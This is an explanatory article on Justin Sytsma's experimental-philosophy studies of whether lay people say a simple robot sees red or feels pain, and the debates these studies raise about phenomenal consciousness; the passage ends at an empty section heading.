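# Justin Sytsma's experiments on which mental states people attribute to robots

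## The claim that consciousness is obvious, and the first experiments on it (2007–2009)

Justin Sytsma is an experimental philosopher best known for studying which mental states people attribute to robots. Experimental philosophers use empirical methods, such as surveys and text analysis, to answer philosophical questions. In a 2010 study by Sytsma and the philosopher Edouard Machery, people with little or no training in philosophy (lay people, or "the folk") tended to say that a simple robot saw red but did not feel pain. Sytsma takes this as evidence that lay people do not share the concept of consciousness that philosophers and many neuroscientists rely on. The study grew out of an earlier argument about whether consciousness, in the philosophers' sense, is obvious to everyone.

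That sense is phenomenal consciousness, the felt side of mental life. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. Seeing red and feeling pain are standard examples. Someone who looks at a ripe tomato registers its colour, but the redness also looks a certain way to them. By contrast, a person can believe for decades, even while asleep, that Wellington is the capital of New Zealand, and on the usual view there is no particular way it feels to hold that belief. Philosophers call the felt qualities of experience "qualia", and they count both redness and painfulness as qualia, though the two hardly resemble each other.

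The "hard problem," as the philosopher David Chalmers named it, is to explain why physical processes give rise to phenomenal consciousness. A neuroscientist can hope to explain how the brain tells red from green by finding the mechanism responsible. But a full description of that mechanism would still seem to leave open why telling them apart comes with any feeling.

There is a hard problem only if there is phenomenal consciousness, and many philosophers say it is obvious that there is. Chalmers calls it "the most central and manifest aspect of our mental lives", a line Sytsma and Machery quote in *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness* (2009). Scientists have made similar claims. Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, wrote that "in a general way we all know what consciousness is like". The appeal to obviousness is powerful because it seems to need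 no theory. Everyone tastes potato chips and stubs toes, so everyone should have the evidence.

### Sytsma's case against obviousness

In *Phenomenological Obviousness and the New Science of Consciousness*, Sytsma (2009) states outright that phenomenal consciousness does not exist. In this paper, however, Sytsma aims only to show that its existence is not obvious from experience. Other arguments for its existence might still succeed, and Sytsma leaves them for another occasion.

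Sytsma accepts that potato chips obviously taste salty, but disputes that experience alone shows the saltiness to be a quality of the taster's mental state rather than of the chip. If experience did show this, people who have never studied the theory should also have at least an implicit concept of phenomenal consciousness, and should treat seeing red and feeling pain as states of the same kind. Sytsma points to evidence that they do not. He suspects that most people think about colour as children do. A child asked where the yellow of a daffodil is will answer "on the daffodil".

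Someone who thinks consciousness is obvious could deny that having conscious experiences means having a concept of consciousness. People might overlook a common feature of their experiences until someone points it out, and then find it undeniable. But this reply weakens the claim that everyone knows about consciousness to the claim that it is obvious once a philosopher has explained it, and the explanation may bring some theory with it.

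Sytsma was then a doctoral student in history and philosophy of science at the University of Pittsburgh and pursued the same question in a dissertation, *Phenomenal Consciousness as Scientific Phenomenon?* (2010). PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, now lists Sytsma on the faculty of Victoria University of Wellington. Sytsma wrote a textbook of experimental philosophy with Jonathan Livengood and edited *A Companion to Experimental Philosophy* with Wesley Buckwalter, both dated 2016. Sytsma, Kevin Reuter and Pascale Willemsen wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's current entry on the field, *Experimental Philosophy* (2026).

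The encyclopedia entry sets out a view of method that the early papers already follow. Philosophers routinely make claims about what people think, and Sytsma and colleagues hold that philosophers should test these claims when they can. They contrast this with consulting one's own intuitions or trying a case out on a class of students. A show of hands lets students copy one another, and a teacher who expects a certain answer may well get it. Individual questionnaires and careful counts guard against both problems.

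In *The Proper Province of Philosophy* (2010), Sytsma argues that some disputes about ordinary concepts require studying how other people use the words. His example is Maxwell Bennett and Peter Hacker's 2003 claim that psychological words apply literally only to whole living animals. Many scientists and philosophers use the words more widely. Both sides are competent English speakers, so neither can settle the dispute by asserting what competent speakers say.

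Sytsma ran three studies of how people apply the word "calculates" to computers and similar machines. In one, participants paraphrased a sentence in which either a cashier or a cash register calculated something. Their paraphrases, such as "added up" and "figured out", did not help predict which of the two they had read about. If people had taken the cash register to calculate only figuratively, one would expect the paraphrases to differ.

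### Two early findings in favour of a folk concept

Consciousness is harder to study this way than calculation, because lay people have no everyday word for it. Reuter, in *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness*, counted 21,011 uses of "consciousness" in a large corpus of American English, but roughly 13,000 came from academic articles and scientific blogs, and many others meant only being awake. In a database of children's conversations, "hurt" occurred 4,348 times, but Reuter found only one case of a child using "conscious" or a related word, while reading a story about a sick rabbit. Experimenters therefore ask about particular states, such as pain or joy, and check whether people sort them the way philosophers do. In this literature, people can have a folk concept without having a word for it.

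In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, the psychologists Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) studied how people perceive minds. They analysed 2,399 online surveys from 2,040 respondents, who compared 13 characters two at a time. The characters included a baby, a frog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Each survey on mental capacities covered just one of 18 capacities, so a respondent might repeatedly judge which of two characters was more able to feel pain.

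The researchers then looked for capacities whose ratings rose and fell together across the characters. Two dimensions accounted for 97% of the variation in the ratings. They called one Experience, which was most strongly tied to hunger, fear and pain, and the other Agency, which included self-control, memory and planning. God scored high on Agency and low on Experience. The two dimensions look a lot like the philosophers' division between states that have a felt quality and states that do not.

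The fit is looser than it first appears. One of the 18 capacities was consciousness itself, which the survey explained as "having experiences and being aware of things". Gray and colleagues report in the paper's supplement that it was tied almost equally to the two dimensions (0.71 for Experience, 0.69 for Agency). The survey also had no question about seeing colours, so it could not show whether people group seeing red with feeling pain. According to Reuter, when Kara Weisman and colleagues (2017) had each participant rate a single entity on many capacities, the states formed three groups, with seeing in the same group as remembering and choosing, and pain in another with hunger and fear.

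The philosophers Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz made the most direct early case that lay people have the concept of phenomenal consciousness. In a 2008 paper, they asked people to rate sentences about a fictional company, Acme Corporation, from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). Some sentences described the company as having beliefs or plans, such as intending to release a new product in January, and their average ratings ranged from 5.2 to 6.6. Others described it as having states that philosophers count as phenomenal, such as great joy or excruciating pain, and their average ratings ranged from 2.1 to 4.7.

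In a further experiment, people found it fairly natural to say that Acme regretted its recent decision (6.1) or was upset about a court's ruling (5.3), but odd to say that it was "feeling regret" (2.8) or "feeling upset" (1.9). Knobe and Prinz concluded that people attribute regret to a company but not the feeling of regret, which would mean that people have a concept of the feeling itself. They also thought that people deny feelings to a company because of what it is physically made of, not because of anything it does.

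### What a company cannot do

Sytsma and Machery replied in 2009 with a test that any such study must pass. To show that lay people have the concept of phenomenal consciousness, researchers must find that people ascribe phenomenal states to some agents and not to others. They must also show that the difference does not merely reflect how the agents behave or the functions of their states, meaning what causes those states and what the states cause. A person with no concept of phenomenal consciousness could still deny joy to a company because companies do not smile or laugh. The second requirement is methodological. People might have the concept and apply it by watching behaviour, so a study that fails the test leaves open whether they have it.

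Knobe and Prinz's comparison of companies with people meets the first requirement, but Sytsma and Machery argued that it fails the second. To show how much the difference in behaviour could matter, they had 51 students at Pittsburgh rate the original sentences and another 22 rate sentences about things that companies or individuals do.

| What the sentence ascribes to Acme | Example | Range of average ratings |
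|---|---|---|
| Beliefs, plans, decisions | wants to change its corporate image | 5.6–6.5 |
| States philosophers count as phenomenal | is feeling excruciating pain | 1.6–4.0 |
| Things companies do | is suing GenCorp | 6.2–6.7 |
| Things individuals do | is eating a burrito with hot sauce | 1.2–2.0 |

The gap in the last two rows is at least as wide as the gap in the first two, and people can recognize that companies do not eat burritos without having a concept of phenomenal consciousness. It also matters that the highest rating among the "phenomenal" sentences went to a sudden urge to pursue internet advertising, the only item on that list that names something a company might do.

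Knobe and Prinz had foreseen part of this objection. They imagined that Microsoft had a department that sent out a warning when cash ran low, and that other departments then stopped their projects and reflected on their mistakes. They argued that this state would play much the same role in the company that depression plays in a person. Sytsma and Machery answered that participants would have to think Acme is actually in such a state, not just that a company could be. They also doubted that people think of depression so abstractly. Lay people often mention sleeplessness, changes of appetite and headaches when they describe depression, and participants gave "Acme Corporation has insomnia" an average of 2.0.

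Another of Knobe and Prinz's results supported their explanation. When they described a chair that a sorceress had endowed with a mind, people readily said that it could feel happy or sad (5.6, against 1.8 for Acme). So people will attribute feelings to something without a human body. But the chair also thinks, makes requests and complains when others carry them out badly, and Sytsma and Machery pointed out that this makes it an individual that behaves like one. The result therefore fits Sytsma and Machery's explanation as well as it fits Knobe and Prinz's.

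### The word "feeling"

The experiment on "feeling regret" is harder to dismiss in this way, because it compares two statements about the same company. But the sentences without "feeling" said what the regret or upset was about, and the sentences with "feeling" did not. When Sytsma and Machery added that information to the "feeling" sentences instead, the preference reversed. "Feeling upset about the court's recent ruling" scored 3.9 and plain "is upset" 3.0; the figures for regret were 3.9 and 3.2. Neither difference was statistically significant, and one of the lower-scoring sentences was the barely grammatical "Acme Corporation regrets". The reversal shows that the original comparison was unsafe, but not what "feeling" contributes, because the new pairs are as unbalanced as the old ones.

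They tried again with a matched pair of sentences. In a short story, a stockbroker described Acme's cash-flow troubles in the same terms as the Microsoft example and concluded either that the company "is depressed" or that it "is feeling depressed". The 48 students rated the two conclusions almost identically, at 4.1 and 4.0. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but Knobe and Prinz's account predicted a large one.

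Adam Arico ran the balanced comparison in *Folk Psychology, Consciousness, and Context Effects* (2010). Arico varied whether each sentence was about a group or an individual (McDonald's or Donald), whether it included "feeling" or a similar word (feeling upset or just upset), and whether it gave context (upset about the court's ruling or about nothing in particular). Adding "feeling" made no significant difference. Adding context made the sentences about groups sound much more natural, but not those about individuals. Much of the oddness of "Acme is feeling upset" therefore seems to come from the reader having to guess what a company could be upset about.

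This removes the 2008 paper's best evidence without showing that lay people lack the concept. Arico reports that the philosopher Uriah Kriegel suggested "upset" might already imply a feeling, so the extra word would add nothing. Arico was not satisfied with Sytsma and Machery's explanation either. He asked how a difference between groups and individuals could explain why people accept some states of a group and reject others. Sytsma and Machery's answer is that joy and pain go with behaviour that companies cannot produce, while plans and decisions go with behaviour that they can. But they had shown only that this could explain the ratings.

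### Why a robot

Sytsma and Machery next wanted to compare two agents that do the same thing in the same situation. If the non-human agent is too unlike a human, as a company is, differences in behaviour may explain any result. But people may treat an agent that is too human, such as the android Data in *Star Trek*, as a person. They therefore chose a fairly simple robot, without a human shape, that performs a task in which a human would see red or feel pain. Other participants would read about an ordinary human doing the same task, described in the same words.

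Sytsma and Machery also planned to put the questions to philosophers. If the stories worked as intended, most philosophers should say that the human saw red and felt pain and that the robot did neither, and the lay answers could then be compared with theirs. Sytsma and Machery conceded that their objection might also apply to their own experiments, since readers could still imagine that the human can do things the robot can't. They hoped only to have reduced that difference.

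Knobe described the robot experiments to a general audience in Scientific American's *Can a Robot, an Insect or God Be Aware?* (2008), before the results were in print. He discussed them alongside a study by Bryce Huebner, whose participants would say that a humanlike robot believed triangles have three sides but not that it felt happy when it got what it wanted. Knobe wrote that all the experiments had "arrived at the same basic answer": people attribute some mental states to robots but not phenomenal ones. This was a fair description of the results for pain and happiness, but it left out seeing red, which philosophers count as a phenomenal state and which Sytsma and Machery's lay participants were willing to attribute to the robot.

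## The robot study of 2010 and the search for an explanation

*Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience* (Sytsma and Machery 2009) reports the robot experiments in full. The preprint dates from 2009 and the journal version from 2010, the year most later authors cite.

### Jimmy and Timmy

The main experiment had two characters: Jimmy, a simple robot with a video camera, wheels and two grasping arms, and Timmy, an ordinary undergraduate. Participants read a short vignette about one of them doing one of two tasks. *Does the Folk Concept of Phenomenal Consciousness Exist?* (Wyrwa, 2022) describes both tasks. In the colour task, the character is in a room with a red, a blue and a green box, has to put the red box in front of the door, and does so. In the pain task, the red box gives an electric shock to whoever touches it, and the character does not try to move it again.

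Participants took the survey online. After the colour task they answered the question "Did Jimmy see red?" (or "Did Timmy see red?"), and after the pain task they answered a similar question about whether he felt pain. They answered on a scale from 1 ("clearly no") through 4 ("not sure") to 7 ("clearly yes").

Lay people leaned towards saying that Jimmy saw red, with an average of 5.15, and away from saying that it felt pain, with an average of 2.54. People with philosophical training averaged 3.48 on whether Jimmy saw red, denied that it felt pain, and attributed both states to Timmy. So the philosophers treated seeing red and feeling pain alike, as Sytsma and Machery had expected, and the lay people did not. The two groups' averages for seeing red fell on opposite sides of the midpoint, "not sure", but the philosophers' average was only half a point below it.

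### From the ratings to the hard problem

The argument that Sytsma and Machery built on this result is short. Sytsma, in *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind*, goes through it again, roughly as follows:

1. If phenomenal consciousness is obvious from ordinary experience, lay people should classify mental states much as philosophers do.
2. If they classify mental states that way, they should treat seeing red and feeling pain alike, and deny both to a simple robot.
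3. Lay people accept that the robot sees red and deny that it feels pain.
4. So phenomenal consciousness is not obvious from ordinary experience.

If the argument works, people who believe in the hard problem because consciousness seems obvious need another reason to believe in it. Like Sytsma's earlier argument, it does not rule out the existence of phenomenal consciousness.

The second premise is the easiest to attack. Someone could have the concept of phenomenal consciousness and still give a split answer, perhaps by supposing that a camera gives a robot visual experiences while nothing in it produces pain. The philosophers' answers are some evidence against this, since they have the concept and mostly did not answer that way. But philosophers also have theories about machines, so their answers may not show what the concept alone would lead someone to say. Wyrwa worries instead that the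 everyday words in the questions may not lead lay people to consider how a state feels at all. Several critics have raised a version of this worry, called the ambiguity objection. They argue that people who say a robot "sees red" mean only that it detects red.

Sytsma and Machery also wrote a version for general readers, *Robot Pains and Corporate Feelings* (2011).

### The valence account

Sytsma and Machery first suggested that lay people sort mental states by valence, rather than as philosophers do. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a state is for the one who has it. Pain is unpleasant, while seeing a red box is normally neither pleasant nor unpleasant. On this account, people deny that Jimmy feels pain because they think that nothing is pleasant or unpleasant for a robot. Sytsma recalls that the idea came partly from the common belief that robots cannot feel pain or emotion.

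Two follow-up experiments seemed to support the account. In one, lay people denied that Jimmy felt anger, which has a valence. The other was about smells. Smelling is a way of perceiving things, like seeing, but many smells are pleasant or disgusting. If people thought robots could perceive and denied them only sensations and emotions, they should have said that Jimmy could smell anything. Instead, lay people were more willing to say that Jimmy smelled an unfamiliar chemical than that it smelled bananas or vomit. People do not know whether they would like the smell of a chemical they have never come across, so it has no valence for them.

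That interpretation is reasonable, but the chemical differs from the other two in more than emotional valence. Its name, unlike "vomit", sounds like something a laboratory instrument would detect.

Wesley Buckwalter and Mark Phelan later tested the account with two experiments, on smells and on felt emotions. They found that whether people attributed these states to a simple robot depended on what they assumed about the robot's functions, and that valence made no difference. They concluded that the original results reflect people's beliefs about robots, not their beliefs about smells or emotions.

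If Buckwalter and Phelan are right, their objection is a problem for Sytsma and Machery's argument against obviousness as well as for the valence account, because both treat answers about a robot as a guide to how people understand mental states. Sytsma and Machery could reply that beliefs about robots do not by themselves explain why the original answers differed for seeing red and feeling pain. A person who thinks the two are the same kind of state, and that robots lack states of that kind, should deny that the robot has either.

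Sytsma himself gave up the valence account. In *Revisiting the Valence Account* (2013), he presented new data against it and offered a different explanation of the robot result.

### The naive account

The naive account, which replaces that explanation, holds that people treat colours and pains as qualities of things outside the mind. They take the colour to be on the box and the pain to be in the injured body part. Sytsma uses "naive" to mean free of theory, not as an insult.

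One idea then explains both answers about Jimmy. To see red, Jimmy needs to have something red in front of it and be able to pick that thing out by looking. The box is red whether or not anyone experiences it, and Jimmy finds it with a camera. Nothing else seems necessary, so people say that Jimmy saw red. To feel pain, Jimmy needs to have a pain in its body. According to Sytsma and Reuter, in *Experimental Philosophy of Pain*, people think that soft, fleshy body parts can have pains in them but hard, metallic ones cannot. On this view, a robot with metal arms has no pain to feel, however good its sensors are.

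The account predicts that if engineers gave Jimmy arms of living flesh but left its computer unchanged, people would be more willing to say that it felt pain when the box shocked it. The valence account gives no reason to expect this, because new arms would not obviously make anything pleasant or unpleasant for a machine that had no such states before.

Sytsma also tested the idea with stories about a human who has an artificial body part. Participants read about a woman who loses a hand in an accident. In one version her new hand is robotic, hard and metallic, and in the other it is bioengineered, soft and fleshy. People were significantly more likely to say that she felt pain when she had the fleshy hand. In a parallel pair of stories, the woman loses her eyes and receives either robotic or bioengineered ones. The type of eyes made no difference to whether people said she saw red.

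This is good evidence against the valence account, because the woman has the same mind in both versions and a pain would be equally unpleasant for her with either hand. The result is weaker evidence that people think pains are located in hands. Someone who thinks that pain is a mental state might assume that a metal hand has no nerves to send the brain a signal. The same person could still accept robotic eyes, since everyone knows that cameras work. A story specifying that both hands sent identical signals to the brain would distinguish between the two explanations.

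The naive account also fits the main experiment better than the follow-ups. If people think of smells as they think of colours, they should take the smell of vomit to be out in the world and say that Jimmy can smell it as easily as it sees red. The original smell result is then hard to explain, unless Buckwalter and Phelan are right that it had to do with the robot's functions. Anger is even harder to explain, since it has no obvious location in an object, like the red of a box, or in a body part, like the pain in an injured arm.

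### What lay people say about colours

The naive account draws on six studies in an earlier paper, Sytsma's *Dennett's Theory of the Folk Theory of Consciousness* (2010). Daniel Dennett was one of the best-known critics of the idea that experiences have qualia, but he thought that ordinary people believe in them. On his view, people take the colours they are acquainted with in perception to be phenomenal qualities. Sytsma argues that Dennett concedes too much by attributing this belief to ordinary people.

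*Sceptical sceptical folk theory theory theory*, a post on the blog Conscious Entities, quotes Dennett on why there seem to be qualia. He writes that it seems as if "science has shown us that colors can't be out there", and that they must therefore be "in here". On this reasoning, people come to believe in qualia after learning some science. This raises the question of whether people with an ordinary education who have not studied philosophy have already made that inference.

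Sytsma's first study suggested that most have not. As Sytsma recounts in *Pain Judgments and T-Tests*, a majority of participants said colours are properties of external objects and denied that they are mental or depend on minds. A majority also denied that spectrum inversion is possible. In this philosophers' scenario, two people look at the same tomato and both call it red, but one has the experience that the other has when looking at grass. The scenario makes little sense to someone who thinks the red is on the tomato, since both people are then looking at the same red.

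If Sytsma is right, the theory Dennett attacked is held mainly by philosophers and scientists, so ordinary people do not need to be talked out of it.

### Pains that nobody feels

The claim about pain is more surprising than the one about colour. Many philosophers think that colours are on objects, but the standard philosophical view is that a pain is a feeling. On that view, a person has a pain exactly when they feel it, so pains can't be unfelt or hallucinated. Philosophers often add that this is common sense. But if people think that pains are in injured body parts, they should disagree that pains must be felt, because a pain could be in someone's leg while their attention is elsewhere.

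In Sytsma's second study, a majority of participants said there is still pain in a badly injured leg when the person is not aware of it. For the third, 54 students in introductory classes read about an injured person who is distracted and does not notice the pain. Sytsma left out five students who had studied too much philosophy or psychology. Most of the others said the person still had the pain.

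Working with Reuter, Sytsma then ran a long series of studies on pain. One of their vignettes is about soldiers who suffer serious injuries, behave normally and deny feeling any pain until the battle is over. When asked to choose, 70.2% of participants said that during the battle the soldier "has pain but does not feel it", and the rest said that he had no pain. The philosopher Christopher Hill, by contrast, had put a similar case to people he knew and reported that they all dismissed the idea of an unfelt pain as absurd. In another of Reuter and Sytsma's studies, 92.2% said that a person can have a pain without feeling it for a while, and 90.2% said that this had happened to them.

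People also allow for the opposite case, in which someone feels a pain that is not there. Reuter, Sytsma and Dustin Phillips told participants about Jenny, who has taken an antidepressant and suddenly feels as if there is a pain in her ankle. According to Reuter, 65% agreed that she might merely be hallucinating the pain.

Some of these experiments are about conjoined twins who share a foot and kick a rock. On the standard view, the twins have two pains because they have two brains. If the pain is in the foot, there is only one. Sytsma and Reuter found that 68.5% of participants chose the answer that the twins felt one and the same pain. In a second version, one twin takes a painkiller and says that the foot does not hurt, while the other still shouts "Ouch!" Here 83.7% said that there was a pain in the foot that the first twin did not feel.

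Sytsma and Reuter reworded the answers to check whether people were speaking loosely, as they do when they say that the sun goes down. 84.0% chose the answer that there "actually is" a pain in the foot, but only 65.7% chose the answer that the pain is "literally" in the foot. That is still a clear majority, but the drop suggests that some of the earlier answers were loose talk.

Reuter also found evidence in how people write about their own pains. People tend to say that a shirt "looks" blue when they are unsure of its colour, and that it "is" blue when they can see it well. If they distinguish between feeling a pain and having one in the same way, they should prefer "feel" for faint pains and "have" for strong ones. Reuter counted search-engine results for English phrases and found that people wrote of "having" a strong pain about three to four times as often as of "feeling" one. For slight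 pains, they used "feel" a little more often than "have". When Sytsma and Reuter repeated the search in German, 70% of the first-person results for small pains used a verb for feeling, compared with 19% for big pains. However, one of the German words for "slight" went against the pattern, and search-engine counts are a rough measure.

Most of this research is on English speakers. Hyo-eun Kim and colleagues (2016) compared Americans with South Koreans and, Reuter reports, found no major differences in how they think about pain. This makes it less likely that the results are specific to English, though a single comparison cannot show that the bodily view is universal.

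### A mixed concept of pain

The philosopher Emma Borg, the psychologist Tim Salomons and their colleagues agree that the standard view does not capture ordinary thinking about pain, but they think the bodily view does no better. In their view, the ordinary concept is "polyeidic", meaning that it contains many ideas, so people think of pain as a feeling or as a condition of the body depending on the situation.

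*Pain priors, polyeidism, and predictive power* (Borg, Fisher and colleagues, 2021) reports a pilot study in which 69 people rated 60 statements about pain from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"). Participants tended to agree that "all pains hurt", with an average of 5.32. They agreed about as strongly that when someone is distracted from a pain, the pain is still there but the person doesn't notice it (an average of 5.48, after converting the paper's reversed score back to the original scale). The first answer fits the view that pain is a feeling, and the second fits the view that it is in the body. It is hard to see a single theory behind both answers, though they don't strictly contradict each other, since someone might think that every pain hurts at some point.

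Borg and colleagues also looked for people who consistently favoured one view. A handful leaned towards the mental view across the 60 statements and one or two towards the bodily view, while most had averages near the middle. The sample is small, and Borg and colleagues call their findings preliminary. Still, the same people answered both ways, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that lay people have a purely bodily concept of pain.

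Reuter and Sytsma have a partial answer. When they asked people whether "all", "most", "some" or "no" pains hurt, only a minority chose "all", although it was the most common answer. This again shows how much depends on the wording, much as Borg and colleagues would expect. Sytsma has since written that ordinary thinking about pain is complicated and that people sometimes treat pains as mental states. He and his critics now disagree mostly about how often people do this.

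A mixed concept of pain weakens the naive account more than the argument about obviousness. If people often think of pain as something that can exist unfelt, then they have not learned from experience alone that pain is a feeling, even if they also think of it in other ways. But the naive account explains why people deny that Jimmy is in pain only if they have the bodily idea in mind when they read about a robot and an electric shock. If they are thinking of pain as a feeling, they may deny it because they think Jimmy has no feelings, not because his arms are metal.

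## Challenges to the robot result and later tests (2011–2026)

Few people are surprised that lay participants denied that a robot felt pain. The argument against obviousness depends much more on their other answer, that the robot, Jimmy, saw red, and critics have mostly attacked that answer. Some thought participants had answered too quickly. Others thought the questionnaire had offered them no better word, or that philosophers mean something different by "seeing red" than other people do.

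### Quick answers and careful ones

Psychologists commonly distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. In 2012, Brian Talbot used this distinction to object that the participants had given fast answers and that only slow ones could bear on the hard problem. His objection is reasonable, because someone who says that consciousness is obvious presumably means that it is obvious to a person who stops to consider their experience, not to a person answering a survey quickly.

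Sytsma and Machery (2012), in *On the Relevance of Folk Intuitions*, replied with three experiments. They changed the box Jimmy moved to blue because a few earlier participants had seemed to take "sees red" as a figure of speech.

In one experiment, people said whether Jimmy saw blue and then took the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of three questions with tempting wrong answers. (A later version asks what place you are in after you pass the runner in second place, and the tempting answer is "first".) Most participants said that Jimmy saw blue, and their test scores did not predict their answers. Other participants took the test beforehand, to put them in a reflective frame of mind, and most of those who got at least one question right also said that Jimmy saw blue. Another group read the story on a very poor printout, because earlier research had suggested that people think harder about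 hard-to-read text. Most of them gave the same answer.

None of these methods guarantees the right kind of reflection, because a person can think hard about Jimmy's camera without considering how blue looks. But the results count against the idea that people would take back their answer if they thought about it more.

Later findings on reflection are mixed. In *Supplemental Materials for "Consciousness, Phenomenal Consciousness, and Free Will"*, Sytsma and Snater found that people who scored higher on the reflection test were slightly more willing to say that an android copy of themselves would see colours (a correlation of 0.18). They also report that Eyuphan Ozdemir, a doctoral student of Sytsma's, had found that higher scorers were less willing to say that Jimmy saw red (−0.29), though that result would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of statistical tests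 Ozdemir ran.

The XPhi Replicability Project selected the original study as one of 40 to repeat. Wyrwa reports that lay people in the replication were again more likely than philosophers to say that the robot saw red.

### A choice of verbs

Brian Fiala, Adam Arico and Shaun Nichols thought that participants had reflected, and that reflection had hidden their first reactions. This was almost the opposite of Talbot's complaint.

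In Fiala and colleagues' "agency model", people automatically classify something as an agent if it has a face, interacts with its surroundings or moves in a distinctive way. They are then inclined to attribute many kinds of mental states to it, including pain. Jimmy moves about and interacts with things, so people should feel some inclination to say that it feels pain. Fiala and colleagues proposed that people deny this because slower thinking overrides the inclination. Their reason was that it is a platitude in our culture that robots have no pain or emotions. In a later study that Sytsma mentions, people still denied that Jimmy felt pain when it had a screen showing a face with changing expressions. The model can explain that result in the same way, which makes it hard to test with questionnaires.

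If slow thinking makes people resist attributing any mental state to a robot, they should also have denied that Jimmy saw red. Fiala and colleagues suggested that participants wanted to acknowledge that Jimmy had processed information about colour, and that "saw" was the only word they had for it. They therefore gave people a list of statements and asked them to select those that seemed right. The statements were that Jimmy (or Timmy) "detected green", "saw green", "located the green box" and "identified the green box". Only 28% selected "Jimmy saw green", compared with 57% for "Timmy saw green".

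Sytsma replied that the platitude is about pain and emotion, so it gives people no reason to deny that robots see. He also thought the list of statements was flawed. Timmy is a normal student who picks out the right box, yet only 57% of participants said that he saw green and only 50% that he detected it. People may find it odd to say that someone "saw green" when the next statement is about "the green box". They may also think that "detected" and "saw" mean the same here and select only the one they read first. Sytsma ran four follow-ups, each keeping the earlier changes and adding another.

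| Experiment | What changed | Participants (both characters) | Share choosing "saw" for Jimmy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiala and colleagues | – | 53 | 28% |
| Follow-up 1 | lay people only; the box is blue | 90 | 42% |
| Follow-up 2 | "saw the blue box" replaces "saw blue" | 100 | just over half |
| Follow-up 3 | "saw" comes first and "detected" fourth | 85 | a larger majority |
| Follow-up 4 | "detected" is gone | 127 | the largest majority |

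The last change, removing "detected", may not answer the objection. Fiala and colleagues thought that people say "saw" because they lack a better word, and "detected" is that word, so removing it partly restores the problem. In Sytsma's defence, Nichols suggested the removal, and participants could still say that Jimmy had located or identified the blue box.

Follow-up 3 is a fairer test because both verbs were on the list. People chose "saw" about as often as "detected", so they were not using "saw" only because they lacked an alternative. But this evidence is weaker, because Sytsma reports a majority significantly above half only for the fourth follow-up. The new wording also differs from the original question, because "saw the blue box" is easier to interpret as a remark about finding a box.

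His critics could also use Sytsma's explanation of the low numbers. If people treat "saw" and "detected" as synonyms when they read about Jimmy, perhaps they never meant to attribute an experience to the robot.

### Two readings of "seeing red"

The most prominent criticism of the robot study is the ambiguity objection. "Seeing red" can mean telling red things from others by their colour (the informational reading) or having an experience with a certain felt quality (the phenomenal reading). Critics say that lay people had the first reading in mind and philosophers the second. If so, the two groups answered different questions, and their disagreement would not be evidence about who has the concept of phenomenal consciousness.

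In *Experiencers and the Ambiguity Objection* (2018), Sytsma defends the original conclusion against this charge. Part of his answer relies on the naive account of colour, on which people think of redness as a quality of the box. If they do, they have no separate idea of a red quality in the mind, and so no phenomenal reading to overlook. This reply is consistent, but it will persuade only someone who already accepts the naive account, so the robot study can't be used to support that account against a critic who raises the ambiguity objection.

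The 2018 paper is mainly a reply to the philosopher Anthony Peressini. In *Blurring Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience* (2014), Peressini argued that asking whether a robot sees red may make little sense unless people already think of the robot as an "experiencer", a being that has experiences at all. Peressini's participants first read an explanation that people are experiencers because they have an "inner life", and that thermostats and burglar alarms are not experiencers. Peressini concluded that lay people do have a notion of felt qualities but take these qualities to be physical.

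Peressini still agrees with Sytsma that the folk notion differs from the philosophers' one. Wyrwa objects that the explanation taught participants a new concept, and that the study therefore measured how they used it rather than what they thought before.

In *On the Matter of Robot Minds*, McLaughlin and Rose (2018) asked about robots that would behave exactly as certain living creatures do. Participants largely denied that robots made of silicon and steel would have the sensations they attributed to the creatures. So people do not judge sensations by behaviour alone, as one would expect if they had a concept of how sensations feel. However, the naive account also predicts the result for pain, since these robots have hard, metallic bodies.

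Some critics had suggested replacing the ambiguous word with "experience", which many philosophers regard as the everyday word for phenomenal consciousness. In *No Problem*, Sytsma and Ozdemir (2019) therefore repeated the robot study across cultures and asked some participants whether Jimmy "experienced red" or "experienced pain". People still tended to say that Jimmy experienced red and to deny that it experienced pain.

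David Chalmers had expected the new word to make a difference and admitted he was surprised, writing that the two phrases "are less different than I thought". But he still held that lay people have a concept of phenomenal consciousness. He argued that most words in this area have several meanings, so people could have the concept even if no single word always expresses it.

### How people use the word "experience"

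Sytsma then helped to show that the replacement word, "experience", also has a problem. In *'Experience', ordinary and philosophical*, Sytsma and Fischer (2023) randomly sampled about 100 uses each of "experience" and "experiences" from three kinds of writing. They each classified every use independently and agreed on the broad category 93.1% of the time. The table gives the share of uses in which the noun referred to something in the mind.

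| Kind of writing | "experience" | "experiences" |
|---|---|---|
| Non-academic | 3.1% | 2.1% |
| Academic, all fields | 13% | 5.2% |
| Philosophy journals | 35% | 75.3% |

Outside universities, people mostly use the word "experience" for knowledge and skill ("work a couple years to get experience") or for events that affected someone. Only five of the non-academic uses were about mental states, and even these were academic or religious in tone. One was in a quotation from a psychoanalyst, and another in a discussion of a philosopher's work on near-death experiences. In the philosophy of mind, by contrast, 65.5% of the uses of "experience" and 86.0% of those of "experiences" were about mental states.

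These figures make the reworded robot question less informative. If "experience" does not ordinarily mean what philosophers mean by it, participants who were asked whether Jimmy "experienced red" need not have read the question in the phenomenal sense. They may have taken it to mean that Jimmy came across something red. The 2019 result is still a good reply to critics who predicted that "experience" would bring out the folk concept, since that prediction failed, but not to someone who thinks that no everyday word will do.

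The corpus study also offers limited evidence about the robot question, because that question used "experience" as a verb and Sytsma and Fischer's non-academic samples contained only 12 uses of the verb. Three of these were about mental states, including one about the extra energy that people "experience" after caffeine or nicotine. Dictionaries list a sense of the verb for emotions and sensations, so "experience pain" is ordinary English in a way that "experience red" is not.

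Sytsma and Fischer's study gives a separate reason to doubt that phenomenal consciousness is obvious to everyone. If it were as central to everyone's life as philosophers say, ordinary people would probably have a word for it, but the leading candidate means something else. This is some evidence that they lack the concept. However, people may talk about phenomenal consciousness in other ways, such as by saying how something looks or what it feels like, and Sytsma and Fischer did not count those phrases.

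### Zombies and brain activity

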